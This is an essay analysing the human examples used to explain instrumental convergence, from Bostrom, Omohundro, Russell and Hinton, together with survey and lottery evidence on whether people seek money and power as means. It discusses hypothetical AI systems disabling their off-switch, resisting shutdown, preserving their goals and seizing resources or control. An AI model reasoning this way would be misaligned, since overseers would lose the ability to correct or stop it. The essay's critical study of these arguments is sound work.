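# Everyday human examples of convergent instrumental goals, and how much they prove

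## What is instrumental convergence, and which everyday examples explain it?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims will pursue many of the same means, such as staying in existence, gathering information and acquiring resources. An agent here is anything that acts in pursuit of aims, such as a person, a company or possibly a machine. The claim matters mostly because of what it would imply about advanced artificial intelligence. If it is true, a machine could come into conflict with people over resources or its own off-switch even though nobody gave it a hostile aim. Few readers have any feel for the aims of such a machine, so writers tend to explain the idea by pointing out that people with quite different ambitions all want money.

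The idea depends on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal (many writers say "terminal") for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final one. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the example of a donor who wants to improve people's lives and so gives to an organisation that helps the poor. If the donor learned that the money left nobody better off, they would stop giving but still care about improving people's lives. A goal can also be both final and instrumental. Most people want to stay alive for its own sake, and also because they have things left to do.

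### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), building on two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro about the "basic drives" of AI systems. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end, so a superb planner could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

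Orthogonality alone makes intelligent machines look unpredictable, because we can't infer their goals from their intelligence. Instrumental convergence makes them somewhat more predictable. Bostrom argues that attaining any of several "instrumental values" would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values.

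Bostrom's paper covers five kinds of instrumental goals. Self-preservation is useful because an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by surviving. Goal-content integrity means preserving one's present final goals, since an agent that has different goals next year will not be working towards this year's. Bostrom considers this in a sense more basic than survival, at least for software, which can copy itself, so the loss of any one copy need not matter much. Cognitive enhancement includes reasoning better and gaining many kinds of information. Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn what one has into what one wants. Resource acquisition is useful because, with mature technology, an agent could use resources such as matter, energy, space and time for almost any purpose.

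All five goals have exceptions, and Bostrom lists many of them. An agent may rewrite its own goals so that trading partners can trust it to keep a bargain. Information that will never alter a decision has no value, at least in standard decision models. New technology takes effort to learn, and gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to use them or whose rivals got to them first. Bostrom worries about a superintelligence to which few of these exceptions apply, one that has no serious competitor and whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire resources without limit and to eliminate threats to itself, possibly including people.

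That is a long way from the modest thought that some things are useful for many purposes, and the one phrase "instrumental convergence" can cover the whole distance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal realization: certain means would raise the chances of achieving a final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
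- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain means.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for catastrophic goal pursuit do not establish it. An everyday example can support goal realization without supporting the other two claims, so it helps to ask which claim each example supports.

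### Subgoals and convergent subgoals

Some popular examples show how one goal can lead to another, but not convergence. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, gave one in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an interview on the podcast One Decision. Asked whether AI has a purpose, Hinton replied that people put purposes into a system by giving it goals, but that the system can also derive others. If its goal is to get from Britain to North America, it can derive the goal of getting to an airport. The example is about an AI system, but many listeners have made the same trip.

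The airport example answers the host's question well, because it explains where a goal that nobody typed in might come from. But getting to an airport doesn't help someone who wants to learn the cello, so the example doesn't show convergence. AISafety.info uses a similar example, filling a cup with water, to illustrate an instrumental goal that serves one particular end.

A means m is instrumental for a goal g when having it makes achieving g more likely, that is, when P(g | m) > P(g | not m). Every plan contains such means. A means is convergent only if this inequality holds for a wide range of different goals, so we can test an example by keeping the means and changing the goal. Hinton's traveller needs the airport to reach North America and would still need it to reach Japan, so the example shows a little convergence, across the narrow family of long journeys. If the goal is something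 other than a journey, the airport no longer helps.

Travel offers a better example. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that drivers have many possible destinations and almost all of them must sometimes stop for fuel. Stopping for fuel therefore serves many different goals, as goal realization requires. But the example covers only the goals of people who are already driving.

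Money is useful for a much wider range of goals. AISafety.info gives "making money" and "going to college" as examples of useful goals that people often settle on even though they want many different things. Money helps with almost any project in a society that has markets, and Thorstad, who rejects the usual arguments for the strongest claim, grants that it would serve many of his own goals. College helps with fewer projects, mostly where employers ask for degrees. Information is closer to money in usefulness, and AISafety.info lists money, influence and information together as resources that would be useful even to a machine that only made paperclips. Health is also widely useful, since illness gets in the way of most projects, and it is the nearest human counterpart to self-preservation on Bostrom's list.

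These examples all bear directly on goal realization. Conclusions about goal pursuit also require the premise that people with very different aims do in fact seek money, health and information, and that they do so for the sake of those aims. That is a factual claim, and it could be false of many people.

AISafety.info has a separate human example for goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's current goals. If someone could make you stop caring about being kind to others, you would probably oppose the change, because the result would be worse by your present values. The example does concern convergence, since keeping your goals serves whichever goals you have. But it is not a very clean example, because it uses a single, flattering goal. Many people who refused would do so partly because they want to be kind people, which is a final goal about their own character. Bostrom counts preferences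 about one's own goals as a separate factor, one that can even lead an agent to change them. A harder test would use a goal that nobody is proud of, such as collecting stamps, since it is much less obvious that a collector would resist a painless loss of interest in them.

### A machine that fetches coffee

The most quoted line in this collection is about a machine. Stuart Russell (2017), a computer scientist at Berkeley, used it in conference slides to answer the objection that designers can avoid the problem by leaving out "human" goals like self-preservation. Death isn't bad in itself, Russell replied: "It's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead." In slides from 2020, Russell rewrote the line as the machine's first-person reasoning that it must fetch the coffee, can't do so if it is dead, and therefore must disable its off-switch. The LessWrong essay *You can't fetch the coffee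 if you're dead* connects the line with Russell's book *Human Compatible* and explains that the goal of serving coffee brings with it an implicit subgoal of staying switched on.

Russell's argument about the coffee-fetching machine derives a reason to survive without assuming a survival instinct, but it uses the word "dead," which describes people and animals. Death is permanent for them, whereas a machine turned off at noon may be running again at one o'clock and can fetch the coffee then. The argument for disabling the off switch works only if the interruption is lasting, or at least harms the task. A listener who hears "dead" is likely to assume permanence, and perhaps feel a little dread, without noticing.

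Like the airport example, the line seems to concern only one task. It illustrates convergence because coffee could so plainly be replaced by another goal. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, told a version with tea on the podcast Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021). A robot on its way to make tea is about to knock over a vase, and its owner rushes for the stop button. The robot can't deliver tea if it is stopped, so it treats the button as another obstacle to work around. Miles soon dropped the tea, saying he didn't like the example, and gave the machine a company's bank balance to maximise instead. The reasoning about the button did not depend on tea. Miles also admitted that any specific example "will seem silly".

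### Where the public hears it

Miles also thought that people who cite the book have often read a summary or watched a video instead, so summaries and videos have more influence than citations suggest. If he is right, what Hinton tells journalists matters a good deal, because interviews like these reach people who will never read Bostrom's paper.

Hinton's account has been fairly stable. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reported a May 2023 talk in which Hinton contrasted people, who have built-in motivations such as finding food and staying alive, with AI systems, which have none. He worried that a system able to create its own subgoals would soon settle on control as "a very good subgoal", since more control helps in reaching other goals. This is instrumental convergence, stated without an example. He gave the airport example in the July 2025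 podcast. A few weeks later, Fortune (2025) quoted his prediction that smart AI systems will very quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.

The airport example gives no reason to expect those two subgoals in particular, though someone who accepts it will find it easy to accept them too, because the same word, "subgoal", is used for all three. The podcast adds to the confusion because, right after the airport example, Hinton brings up a battle robot whose makers would want to give it goals like "don't get wiped out". Those makers would be building in a concern for survival, whereas the argument about subgoals is supposed to show that it would arise without anyone building it in.

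Hinton's most recent interviews use fewer everyday human examples. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, summarised a September conversation with the *Atlantic* in which Hinton imagined an AI system that was given the task of reducing carbon dioxide and might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. The conversation still referred to subgoals and explained in human terms that a much smarter system would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, quoted Hinton in November on what could happen if such a system saw humanity as "an obstacle to getting what it wanted", with no everyday example. General audiences still get the idea in everyday language about wanting things and having someone in the way.

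Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a site of explanatory articles, illustrates the idea without people. In its example, aliens with unknown aims build a superconducting cable. Crossing the universe, supporting biological life and making paperclips all take energy, which has to be carried somehow, so the cable would make sense under any of those aims.

If a cable can illustrate instrumental convergence, the money and coffee examples must be popular for some other reason. They may just be easier to picture, but they may also help persuade readers that the claim is true. Russell came up with the coffee line to answer a doubter, and AISafety.info introduces money and college with the words "We can see some degree of instrumental convergence among humans", which presents them as observations. If the human examples persuade as well as clarify, the case for the conclusion is weaker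 without them.

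## What do the authors who use human examples use them for?

Whether an argument can do without its examples depends on what the writer wanted from them. A writer could use the observation that people with very different ambitions all want money in at least five ways:

- Clarification: it gives a newcomer an idea of what "instrumental convergence" means. The observation needn't even be true. A made-up country where everybody collects cowrie shells, whatever they plan to do with their lives, would serve just as well.
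- Instance: here are some agents with different aims, and here is a means that all of them seek. Now the observation has to be true, and if it is, it adds something to the case for the general thesis.
- Analogy: people converge on money, AI systems resemble people in whatever respects produce the convergence, so AI systems will converge on something too. People are the known side of the comparison and machines are the unknown side.
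- Intuition: readers run through their own ambitions, find that money would help with each, and come away feeling that the thesis could hardly be false.
- Counterexample: a human case can also tell against a thesis. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty has aims and doesn't want money. That refutes the claim that every agent wants it, though not the claim that many do.

Few writers say which of these uses they intend, and a reader can easily mistake an illustration for evidence. One rough test is to delete the example and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the example was supplying a premise that someone needs to defend. Otherwise, it was only there to help the reader.

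### Deleting the example

This removal test comes from a dispute about thought experiments in physics. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, John Norton argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. He thinks pure thought can only rearrange what we already know, so anything a thought experiment teaches us about the world must have gone in as a premise. One of his cases is Einstein's rotating disk, where we imagine laying measuring rods across a spinning disk and around its rim. The rods across the disk move at right angles to their length and keep that length, while the rods on the rim move lengthwise and, by special relativity, shrink. More rods fit around the rim as a result, so the measured circumference is more than π times the diameter, and the disk's geometry isn't Euclidean. The disk makes the reasoning easier to follow, but the content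 comes from special relativity.

According to Norton, thought experiments contain details that don't affect the generality of the conclusion. We can therefore replace a thought experiment with an argument "without loss of demonstrative power", though Norton concedes that the argument may be harder to follow.

Russell's argument about fetching coffee doesn't need the coffee or any claim about people. A machine that is switched off can't finish most tasks, so most tasks give it a reason to stay on. But an argument that uses people who want money to get from "agents have different aims" to "agents seek the same means" relies on a factual claim about those people, unless the writer also gives a general reason, such as that resources have many uses. With that reason, the argument doesn't need the people.

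An argument can pass the test of being written out without pictures and still be bad. Norton imagines a helicopter rotor whose designer keeps doubling its radius and halving its speed. Each step leaves the lift unchanged, so an infinitely large rotor would apparently hold up its load without turning. But a rotor that doesn't turn produces no lift at any size, so the infinite one should produce none. Both lines of reasoning can be written out without the pictures, and at least one of them contains a mistake.

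In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher James Robert Brown argues that a few thought experiments do more than Norton allows. His favourite is Galileo's. If heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, a musket ball tied to a cannonball should make the pair fall faster than the cannonball alone, because the pair weighs more. But the musket ball should also slow the cannonball, so the pair should fall more slowly. The contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed, and we can work this out without dropping anything. Brown concludes that we can sometimes "see" a law of nature with the mind's eye, much as some philosophers of mathematics believe that we perceive numbers.

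Brown also has a more modest objection, which matters more for human examples. Being able to rebuild a thought experiment as an argument doesn't show that the argument is what convinced us. We judge which of two people is bigger by looking at their shapes. Even if the person we picked always had more molecules, that wouldn't show that we had been counting molecules. Brown's test case is a picture that proves the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers. When he asked audiences of mathematicians whether they could see the standard proof, by mathematical induction, in the picture, about half said yes and the other half insisted they couldn't.

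Norton claims that a thought experiment justifies its conclusion only as far as the rebuilt argument does, and that anyone who performs one is in fact going through an argument. Brown's molecules example is evidence against the second claim but not the first, and the removal test depends only on the first. We can use the test to find what supports a conclusion, but not what persuaded a particular reader.

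Brown's stronger view probably doesn't help the human examples. He thinks only a few thought experiments give us knowledge of nature without new data, and nobody can learn just by thinking whether people seek money whatever their aims. The coffee line is closer to Brown's cases, but its point, that a machine can't fetch anything when it is off, is so obvious that Norton could simply state it as a premise.

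### Analogies that predict and analogies that display a principle

Many human examples are comparisons between people and machines. In *Analogies and Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier (1989) distinguishes between inductive and a priori analogies, which work very differently.

An inductive analogy starts from a real case and makes a prediction. Campaigners who believe that citizens can abolish war sometimes point out that citizens helped to abolish slavery. This argument works only if slavery was in fact abolished, citizens played a large part in abolishing it, and war resembles slavery in the ways that matter for reform.

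An a priori analogy can use an entirely invented case. Govier's example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a violinist who will die unless he stays connected to another person's body. Thomson used it to argue that a pregnant woman need not keep a fetus alive, even if the fetus is a person. We are supposed to see that the other person has no duty to stay connected, and then to treat relevantly similar cases the same way.

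Govier points out that stating the general principle behind an a priori analogy makes the invented case logically redundant. If the principle is that everything with certain features has some further property, and the disputed case has those features, the conclusion follows without the violinist. Govier still doesn't think we should rewrite all such analogies as deductions, partly because the general principle is often more doubtful than the conclusion. For example, we may be more confident in our judgment about the violinist than in any general rule that covers his case.

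James Freeman (2013), in *Govier's Distinguishing A Priori from Inductive Arguments by Analogy*, says that the invented case in an a priori analogy illustrates a general connection, so one good case may be enough. In an inductive analogy, the cases are evidence for the connection, so the argument gets stronger as they become more numerous and varied. We can therefore tell the two apart by asking whether more cases would help. Someone who understands why a switched-off machine can't fetch coffee learns nothing further from hearing that it can't fetch tea. But if the claim is that people with different aims all seek money, ten thousand people from forty countries are much better evidence than the reader's circle of friends. So if the money example is evidence at all, it is inductive evidence.

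Govier's categories don't fit instrumental convergence perfectly. She describes a priori analogies as ending in a decision about how to treat or describe something, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about what helps agents. Still, her distinction between a priori and inductive analogies matches two of Thorstad's claims fairly well. An invented case can show the principle behind goal realization, that a certain means would help with many goals. Goal pursuit is a prediction about behaviour, so an argument for it that compares machines with people is an inductive analogy, and needs both true facts about people and a relevant similarity between people and machines.

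### Omohundro's chess robot

The earliest of the founding texts, Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), uses almost no human examples. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He argued that goal-seeking systems will try to understand and improve themselves, that self-improvement will push them towards rational economic behaviour, and that such systems will protect themselves and their goals and acquire resources.

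Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in Memphis that March. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he responds to a previous speaker on the ethics of military robots, who had suggested that some of the audience might wish the talk were about chess machines. Omohundro says that even a chess robot could be dangerous, because it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

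He first defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. He then brings in the expected utility theorem from economics. Roughly, an agent must act as if it assigns a number to each outcome, weights the numbers by how probable it thinks the outcomes are, and chooses the action with the highest total. Otherwise it can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return.

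Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This traveller will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Evolution and markets remove such irrational habits only when a competitor is exploiting them, but Omohundro argues that a self-improving machine would look for all its possible weaknesses and repair any it could fix with little effort. He then concludes that a robot can't play chess once it has been turned off, and that more resources mean better results for almost any goal.

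The theorem holds without the traveller example, though how much it proves about real machines is a separate question. Elsewhere in the talk, Omohundro compares a program that inflates its own count of chess victories with a rat pressing a lever for pleasure and an alcoholic taking a drink, but only to explain the fault. He comes close to citing people as evidence once, when he calls self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and then mentions that the human self-improvement industry is worth $8 billion a year. That is a poor example, since people who buy self-help books may simply want to be happier or thinner. But he doesn't need it, because he has already argued that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient performs better from then on.

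Omohundro returned to the robot in a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). He first gives the general reasoning, that most goals require physical and computational resources and that more resources usually bring better outcomes. He then introduces the robot "to develop an intuition about the drives". He likens these drives to human and animal ones in only one respect, that agents act on them unless something stands in the way.

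Omohundro does use another human comparison in the post as evidence, though for a different conclusion. He writes that a chess robot with a simple goal would behave like a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess, and adds estimates that sociopaths make up 4% of the population, 20% of prisoners and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes. He argues that laws and their enforcement usually keep these people from causing harm, so we should build similar legal structures for machines, as well as giving them cooperative goals. This is a predictive analogy in Govier's sense. It supports his proposed remedy, and the argument that the drives exist does not depend on it.

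Publicity for the paper from which Omohundro took this post gave the comparison with humans more prominence. Cision's press release, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, quotes his remark that a robot can't play chess in a future where it has been unplugged, then mentions the *Terminator* films and likens a rational machine to "a human being or animal seeking self-preservation". Omohundro had argued that the robot would protect itself in order to play chess, but a reader of the release could reasonably conclude that it would share an animal's instinct for self-preservation.

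Omohundro's shortest version of the argument uses no human examples. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced each drive to a conditional. For example, if you want to play chess well and can't play once you're switched off, you should try to stay on. He wrote others for getting resources, keeping the same goal, making copies and improving one's algorithms. He complained that critics had dismissed the idea as "anthropomorphizing", although his nine-year-old nephew could understand it and explain it to friends.

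The removal test could delete only the word "you" here, which invites readers to put themselves in the robot's place. The sentence would lose nothing if it were about "a system" instead. The word "should" matters more. The conditional gives the robot a reason to avoid being turned off, which is goal realization. Goal pursuit also requires that the robot notice the reason and act on it, and the 2008 talk's definition of an intelligent system supplies this.

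After stating the conditionals, Omohundro writes that the drives apply to anything trying to accomplish something, including biological minds, committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. He reasons from the general claim to these examples, and doesn't use them as evidence that chess robots will resist being turned off. If people didn't behave this way, that would count against his theory, but he would still have his original reason for expecting it of robots.

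### Bostrom's people

Bostrom uses far more human examples in his 2012 paper. He explains that considering how the thesis applies to human beings lets him set out some "essential qualifications".

Before he reaches the five goals, Bostrom uses a human example in a footnote to correct Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a mental pull that willpower can sometimes resist. We wouldn't normally say that a typical person has a drive to fill out their tax return, yet filing taxes may be "a fairly convergent instrumental goal" for people in contemporary societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with many of their other plans. This is a good example of convergence, since hardly anybody values filing taxes for its own sake, but Bostrom uses it to explain that an agent can pursue a convergent goal without any urge to do so.

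He gives no human example to support his claim about self-preservation. He notes that people often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, and that artificial agents need not. So someone running out of a burning house tells us little about whether an agent that didn't value its survival for its own sake would still protect itself as a means to something else.

Human behaviour seems to count against goal-content integrity, the aim of keeping one's final goals unchanged. Bostrom observes that we often seem happy to let our values drift, and sometimes change them on purpose. For example, someone deciding to have a child may not particularly value that future child at the time, or even like children, but may predict that they will come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests ways to reconcile this with his thesis. The person might already want to become someone who cares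 about another person like this, or might want the experiences and social role of a parent, which require the change in values. These accounts are plausible for some parents, but they also show how hard it is to test the thesis on people, because almost any change of heart can be explained by an earlier goal that it served.

In discussing cognitive enhancement, Bostrom mostly lists reasons for people to stay ignorant. Much information has nothing to do with our goals, learning takes time and effort, and we can often rely on experts. We may also value some kinds of ignorance for their own sake, or find that knowing less makes our commitments more credible. He compares academics who have just received tenure to the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

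This part of the paper also partly weakens Omohundro's traveller example. Bostrom accepts that a clever bookmaker could take money from someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability. But a person who never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of sorting them out. An agent therefore has no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. Omohundro also recognised that repair uses resources, since his machine fixes only what it can fix with few of them, but the two differ in how much repair they expect.

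Bostrom's human example for technological perfection is the Luddites. Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good instrumental reasons, because they expected the looms to make their skills worthless. Better technology did not help the weavers achieve their goals when other people owned it, so they are a counterexample to the simple claim that agents want better technology. Bostrom concludes that the costs and benefits of a technology depend on its social setting and on whose final goals we are considering.

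Resource acquisition is the only one of the goals that people pursue roughly as the thesis would lead us to expect. They usually seek far more than they need to stay alive. But Bostrom attributes much of this to social motives such as gaining status, mates, friends and influence. He recognises that readers might therefore suppose that a superintelligence with no society to impress would be content with modest resources. He calls that supposition "entirely unwarranted" and bases his own argument on what mature technology would make possible. So Bostrom expects the human analogy to mislead here, where it would be most natural, and tells readers not to rely on it.

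Bostrom's arguments for the five goals don't depend on these passages, because he states them for agents in general. But deleting the passages would remove many of his qualifications and make the thesis look stronger than the one he defended. One could object that the human cases are more damaging than he admits. People were the most intelligent agents anyone knew of in 2012, and if they often have good reason not to pursue these goals, that is some evidence against the claim that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom can answer that most of the exceptions arise because we live among other agents who can help, judge, cheat or compete with us, and that they wouldn't apply to a superintelligence without rivals. That may be right, but it depends entirely on what such a machine would be like, which we can't learn from human cases.

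Arbital's explanatory entry also uses human examples to show the limits of the thesis. One makes the same point as the tax return. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, and it would be silly to infer that passengers have a special drive to buy tickets and would buy any you offered them.

Another example is a traveller who wants to get to San Francisco. Buying a ticket from a stranger for $20,000 would make the trip more likely than staying at home, but no sensible traveller would do it when they could pay an airline $400 and keep the rest of the money for other things. The example makes the gap between goal realization and goal pursuit obvious. To show that agents will pursue a means, we have to show that they have no better alternative, not just that the means would help.

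### A popular account without its examples

Popular writers more often use human examples to support the thesis, and some offer little other support. Apart from the example of going to the airport to travel to North America, Hinton's podcast answer only states that a system can derive goals that nobody gave it. In his 2023 talk, he had at least given a reason, that more control helps in reaching other goals.

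The introductory article from AISafety.info is a fairer test, because it contains both an argument and several human examples. It describes an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and explains why each of five instrumental goals much like Bostrom's would lead to more paperclips. For example, if someone changed the AI's goals, there would probably be fewer paperclips.

The article could drop the person who would refuse to stop caring about kindness and Russell's coffee line, because it has already given the paperclip version of the reasoning in both. It could also drop its closing sentence, about people who want different things but converge on making money or going to college, and the five paperclip arguments would still stand.

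The article defines instrumental convergence as a claim about systems with a wide variety of final goals, but its paperclip maker has only one. Apart from a remark that basic resources "could be processed to serve almost any goal", only the sentence about people shows agents with different goals adopting the same means. The rest explains why one unusual machine would want five things. Many readers will generalise by swapping paperclips for something else, but the article doesn't do this for them.

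A writer could fill part of this gap without mentioning people. Arbital checks resource acquisition against four goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, and building a happy civilisation that spans galaxies. Matter and energy help with all four. The button is the hardest case because pressing it takes almost nothing, but an agent that wanted to be ever more certain that the button stayed down could always use more energy to protect it. Four invented goals are better than one for showing that a means is widely useful, but they can't show that real agents with different aims seek the same things, which is what the sentence about money and college was meant to report.

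## Do people want money, health and information whatever their aims?

People with different aims all want money, but this is evidence of convergent instrumental goals only if they want it as a means to those aims, as when a nurse wants money for a house and a sailor wants it for a boat. If they wanted money the way they want sugar, the desire would be a shared taste, and we would learn nothing from it about how agents with different final goals choose their means.

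Surveys can show whether people want something, but finding out why is harder. Someone who wants money as a means and someone who wants it for its own sake behave alike most of the time. Their behavior should differ when money stops being useful, because the person who wanted it as a means should then want it less. Economists and psychologists have run several experiments that in effect test for this difference, mostly while studying other questions.

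### Money

Money is useful only because other people will take it. The economist R. A. Radford, a prisoner of war in the Second World War, later described how cigarettes became the currency of his camp. Bread, jam and shirts all had prices in cigarettes, so even a prisoner who didn't smoke had good reason to accept them. That reason was purely instrumental, and it would have disappeared if the other prisoners had stopped accepting cigarettes.

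The camp also shows that convergence on money is partly circular, since each person wants the currency because the others do. If ten thousand people with different ambitions all want dollars, most of them are relying on the same fact, that shops and employers deal in dollars, so their agreement doesn't amount to ten thousand independent discoveries that dollars are useful. Coins and notes didn't exist for most of our species' history, so the claim about money can hold only for people who live with markets. Food, tools and shelter are better candidates for universal means, because they work without anyone's agreement.

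Does everyone in a market society want more money than they have? Economics textbooks often describe human wants as unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this with 7,860 people. They asked each person to imagine an "absolutely ideal life" and then choose a prize in an imaginary lottery. As Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, the prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold at each step to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world. Every prize had the same odds, so choosing a bigger one didn't lower the chance of winning. Participants also didn't have to think about the long hours or crimes it might take to get so much.

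In every country, only a minority chose the top prize, ranging from 8% to 39%. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. A country's level of development made no difference. People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence.

Choosing $10 million over $100 billion doesn't fit easily with the idea that people treat money purely as a means. The winner of $100 billion could keep $10 million and give away the rest, so anyone with a use for the surplus, such as a favourite charity, should have taken the larger prize. Many people may have expected a vast fortune to bring trouble. Others may have answered how much their own ideal life would cost, which the wording invites. Someone who wants to eradicate malaria could use the whole $100 billion, but may not think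 of malaria when asked to picture an ideal life. Those who chose the maximum were more likely to say that they would use the money to help others. But they ranked helping others no higher among their values than anyone else did, so some may have been justifying a large request.

The smallest prize on offer was $10,000, so the researchers couldn't have found a person who wanted no money at all. Their result is evidence against the claim that people want as much money as possible, but it is consistent with people wanting more than they have, since $10 million is far more than most people own.

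Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, then re-examined American surveys of 11,865 people that the economist Richard Easterlin had used to argue that wants grow as fast as incomes. The surveys, which ran from 1975 to 1991, listed ten goods, such as a second car and a vacation home, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. About a third already had everything on the list that they wanted, and people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants on average. Ten goods don't cover everything a person might want, but the surveys also asked about wealth in general. Bain's polemical essay *Is modern economics built on a lie?* reports that only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. The essay also quotes a journal editor who replied that very few economists believe in literal insatiability. Still,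 the figures count against the idea that all ambitions lead people to want wealth.

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found evidence that points the other way. They compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within a country, and found that reported well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, with no sign of an income at which it stops rising. This means that every tenfold increase adds about the same amount. If that held for fortunes of any size, going from $10 million to $100 billion, which is four tenfold steps, would do more for a person than going from $10,000 to $10 million, which is three. Yet most people in the 33 countries turned down the increase from $10 million to $100 billion, even though it would have cost them nothing.

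Wolfers's data come from incomes that people have, however, and nobody knows whether the pattern extends to billions. The data also show what accompanies a higher income, not what people want. Together, the two lines of research support goal realization better than goal pursuit, because more money seems to help at every income anyone has studied, yet many people are content to stop seeking more.

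Real windfalls are better evidence than imaginary ones. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players and compared people who had the same odds but won different amounts. Lottery players might care unusually much about money, but one of the three lotteries was for holders of savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest, a type of account that about half of all Swedes had in the late 1980s. Winning a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced yearly earnings by about 5.5% of the average for more than ten years. These winners worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and about two in a hundred stopped working.

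American lottery winners cut back more on work. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used the tax records of 90,731 winners of working age. The average win was worth about $8,000 a year for life after tax, and winners' wages fell by about $3,800 a year, or 11%. For each extra dollar a year, households earned about 50 cents less, paid about 10 cents less in tax and spent about 60 cents more. Higher earners used more of their winnings to work less. The top quarter reduced their yearly earnings by $3.10 for every $100 they won, and the bottom quarter by $1.30.

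People who want wages mostly for what wages buy would behave like this. When the prize covered part of their needs, they worked somewhat less and bought some other things. But the sums were too small to show much more. A winner with an extra $8,000 a year still has a retirement to pay for, and might stay at work because they love money, like their job or just need the rest of their salary. It is perhaps more revealing that American winners saved most of the prize for later years, presumably without knowing exactly what they would want then. Saving makes good sense if money is valuable because it will serve whatever aims come along.

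Some people come to want money for itself. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that money is worth only what it will buy, but that the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues found similar behaviour in a laboratory experiment. Volunteers could relax to pleasant music or put up with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates, which they had to eat before they left. Many earned more than they could eat. They worked about as hard when chocolates came quickly as when they came slowly, and seemed to stop when they were tired, not when they had enough. They earned less excess when prompted to think about what they would do with the chocolates. So a person can start collecting something for a purpose and continue out of habit, and an observer who sees only the collecting will mistake it for planning.

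### Power over other people, or freedom from them

AISafety.info lists influence beside money among the things useful to almost any agent, and Hinton thinks a capable system would want control for the same reason. The fact that people with all sorts of ambitions seek power is evidence for convergent instrumental goals only if they seek it because it helps them, rather than because they enjoy it. Economists have recently found ways to separate these motives by giving people power that is of no use to them.

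*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017) reports an experiment in which two players were each due $12.30. One of them could give up as much as $2 for the right to set the other's payment at anything from nothing to $16.30. Buying this right could not increase the buyer's own earnings. A buyer might have wanted the other player to have more, so the experimenters later offered the same payments as a fixed package, with no choice involved. Anyone who had paid to set the other player's payment but refused to pay for the identical result must have valued the choice itself. About 36% of the subjects valued power in this way, some of them alongside a concern for the other player. About 47% cared only about their own earnings. The preference for power almost vanished when the recipient was a charity, and also when buyers could only have a computer pick the other player's payment at random.

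In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let 193 University of Arizona students buy power over a partner's payment. The more they spent, the wider the range from which they could choose the payment. Many bought a wider range than they needed for the payment they chose. Many also spent as much to control a points score that didn't affect anyone's earnings as they had spent to control real money. However, 24% bought power at most once in eleven rounds.

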